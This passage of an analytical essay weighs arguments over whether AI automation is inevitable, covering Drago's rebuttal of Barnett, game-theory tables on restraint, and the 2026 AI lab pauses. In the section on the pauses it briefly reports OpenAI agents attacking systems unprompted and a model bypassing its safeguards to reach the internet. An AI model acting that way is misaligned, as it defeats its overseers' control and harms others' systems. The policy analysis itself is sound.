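The same critics point out that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it was far less useful for a script with thousands of characters. They are right that the technology's effects depended on the society that had it. Another critic uses the same case to argue for convergence, because computers now print the whole Chinese script easily. This is also right, but about a later period, after several centuries in which Europe changed a great deal.

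The critic who argues for convergence accepts that automation is inevitable, because people always need to produce things and eventually adopt whatever serves a purpose better. Cornelis Drebbel built a submarine in 1620, for example, long before navies had any use for one. On this account, people can still choose who owns the machines and who benefits from them. This objection challenges the claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, but not the first five steps of the argument. It succeeds, since two countries could automate equally fast and share the proceeds very differently. But people can make that choice only if they remain in control of the machines, so the objection does not address the fear of an existential catastrophe.

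### Drago's rebuttal

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, answers Barnett and his co-authors section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks a similar belief about technology lets people avoid blame for what they build. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users.

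Drago disputes the first two steps by listing inventions that came late or disappeared. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over 60 miles long, but had no carts. The Incas carried goods on llamas but never harnessed the animals to wheeled vehicles. Greek craftsmen made a geared device in the second century BCE that predicted the movements of the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

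A determinist can answer that all these things came in the end. Drago calls that answer unfalsifiable, because any missing invention could still be on its way. He is right about the claim that every useful technology comes eventually. But the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist can be tested, and his examples count strongly against it. Barnett and his co-authors need this second claim to persuade engineers that somebody else will soon do the work without them.

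Drago's best argument concerns step 3. Barnett and his co-authors say that nuclear power was easy to restrain because it had good substitutes. Drago replies that people can create substitutes. For decades nothing could replace fossil fuels at a similar price, but governments and investors funded solar and wind power while they were still uneconomic, and both became competitive. A technology that looks impossible to give up today may therefore look different after 20 years of work on an alternative. However, the world still burns a great deal of coal, oil and gas, so a good substitute makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

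Drago also uses the modern AI industry as an example. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff expected little from it. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer. They probably did speed up its development, but falling computing costs would have made the same work easier for somebody else, and nobody can say whether the difference was decades or a few years.

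On step 4, he argues that AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them, because more people would buy it, and its makers would then get more feedback and improve it faster. He admits he can't guarantee this. He also thinks it has to happen soon, because people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools. This is a version of Arthur's lock-in.

He relied partly on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and some later evidence weakens his case. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight tasks, with no human input between attempts. In some cases the designs were at least ten times better than published ones. This was the company's own account, and the work was unusually easy to automate because a program scored each attempt,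 whereas most jobs have no automatic scorer.

Drago disputes step 6 by quoting Barnett's own forecast that wages have a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Barnett expects people to live on investments, welfare and charity instead, and notes that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale. Drago answers that governments that live on oil revenue and don't need their citizens' work have mostly treated them badly. The technology alone can't settle this disagreement, because whether full automation is good depends on political choices that Barnett and his co-authors leave out of their argument for speed.

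One of Drago's objections is that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would have no need to work for it, and he says that Karl Marx and Calvin both behaved as though they were wrong. This objection fails because someone can believe an outcome is certain and still want it sooner, which is what the founders of Mechanize say they want.

### Whether people could learn to coordinate

Step 3 also assumes that people will be no better at coordinating in future than they were when past attempts at restraint failed. Another critic of Mechanize argues that humanity, though still not very coordinated, has become more so over time, and that a civilization that could act deliberately could choose among technologies. The critic expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

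This objection is logically sound, because failures under weak institutions don't show that stronger ones would fail too. Small improvements could also make a large difference. In the earlier example of a ban that ten countries must keep, the chance that all ten comply rises from 35 to 90 per cent if better inspection raises each country's chance from 90 to 99 per cent. But the argument shows only that step 3 could become false. Nobody has shown that coordination is improving fast enough to matter for AI, and the expiry of nuclear treaties suggests that it can get worse.

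### If we do not build it, others will

Barnett and his co-authors tell engineers that if they decline to automate the economy, somebody else will. If ten equally capable companies are trying to build a dangerous system, and each has an arrival rate of 0.02 a year, their combined rate is 0.2 a year.

| Companies that stop | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
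| None | 0.20 | 5 years | 86% |
| One | 0.18 | 5.6 years | 83% |
| Five | 0.10 | 10 years | 63% |
| Nine | 0.02 | 50 years | 18% |
| All ten | 0 | No arrival | 0% |

Each of the ten companies can truthfully say that stopping alone would delay the system by only about seven months, yet together they determine whether anyone builds it at all. The argument therefore works for one company that takes the others' behaviour as given, but not for the whole industry, because if all ten stopped, there would be no other companies to build the system except in countries outside any agreement.

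If all the staff of the company that stops join its rivals, stopping may cause no delay. If the company is well ahead and the others mostly copy it, the delay could be much longer than seven months.

Belief also affects what companies do. Suppose two developers each rate the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if they build alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if they hold back while the other builds. A developer who thinks the other will build with probability *p* expects

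- 3(1 − *p*) from holding back, and
- 2(1 − *p*) + *p* from building.

Holding back is better if *p* is below one half. Two developers who each think the other will probably build will both build, so both predictions will come true. If each had trusted the other to hold back, both would have done so and preferred the result. In this case, believing that the technology is inevitable helps make it so.

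If the temptation is stronger, with building alone worth 4 instead of 2, building is better by one point whatever the other developer does. Reassurance won't help then, but a penalty worth more than one point would. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these cases is closer to the truth. People who think companies are mainly afraid of each other should expect shared promises to work, while those who think companies mainly want to win should expect only enforcement to work.

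Drago describes a more direct way for the belief to come true. Very few people can advance the most powerful AI systems, so companies compete fiercely to hire them. If talk of inevitability persuades more of them to join these companies, it raises the arrival rate. This is plausible, although high pay and interesting work may persuade many more.

Researchers who warn about AI can also encourage the belief that advanced AI is inevitable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the investment, chips or politics that AI development depends on. Most treated growing capability "as a given", which the reviewers link to technological determinism. They add that precise-looking probabilities carry authority and so put pressure on people to act. Their review covers only peer-reviewed papers found in September 2024,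 so it leaves out the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place. Some papers may also omit investment because they are about something else. The reviewers did not measure whether such papers changed what anyone did.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point about the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He called it "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", since people who hold it may not try to prevent the disaster. Yet he also called humanity's passage through powerful AI "inevitable", and he thought that even slowing it substantially was untenable. AI's arrival could consistently be fixed while its outcome remains open, but he did not explain why only beliefs about the outcome can be self-fulfilling.

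### The pauses of 2026

Within eight months, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that one was needed because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have been nearly useless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His case for delay therefore depends on how people use the time, as does the earlier calculation about whether to wait.

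OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we need to pace the frontier", Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

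Anthropic followed on 30 November, though no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January or later. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on security.

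Amodei proposed that a law covering every leading developer require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a company needs 120 days between generations of models, adding the whole wait would extend that to 180 to 210 days.

| Wait after each model | Days per generation | Generations in two years | Generations needed to gain a year |
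|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 6.1 | – |
| 14 days | 134 | 5.4 | 26 |
| 60 days | 180 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 90 days | 210 | 3.5 | 4 |

The voluntary wait would slow development only slightly, while the legally required one could gain the year Amodei wants within about four to six model generations. It would take more generations if companies did other work on the next model while they waited, because each wait would then cause less delay.

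Within days of the September essay, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) questioned the motives for slowing down and raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat". Anthropic's November delay came less than two weeks after it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it could afford to wait. A delay has the same effect on the date whatever the motive, but a company that slows down when it is convenient will probably speed up again once waiting becomes inconvenient.

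The pauses are evidence against the claim that a developer can only hasten AI or leave it to others, because two leading companies did neither, at least briefly, and tried to get their rivals to join them. The pauses don't contradict the claim that advanced AI will eventually arrive, since Barnett and his co-authors had already allowed for delay. Neither company proposed to stop permanently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and ask for limits on how far it surpasses people.

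Both companies want common rules for all developers instead of leaving each to decide for itself. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Lotz notes that the American states have so far led on regulating AI. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while restricting China's supply of advanced chips. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which can help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

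In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that this objection assumes others would keep going, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The question is useful because "infeasible" and "undesirable" need different evidence. Reliable inspection in China would weaken the claim that a stop is infeasible, but it would not persuade someone who wants the benefits of AI and believes that careful developers can make it safe.

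A few months of pauses are also very weak evidence of permanent restraint, for the same reason that 25 years without a human clone are weak evidence of it. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither company has yet had to keep its promise when it could build a much more powerful system, did not know how to control it, and expected a rival to go ahead.
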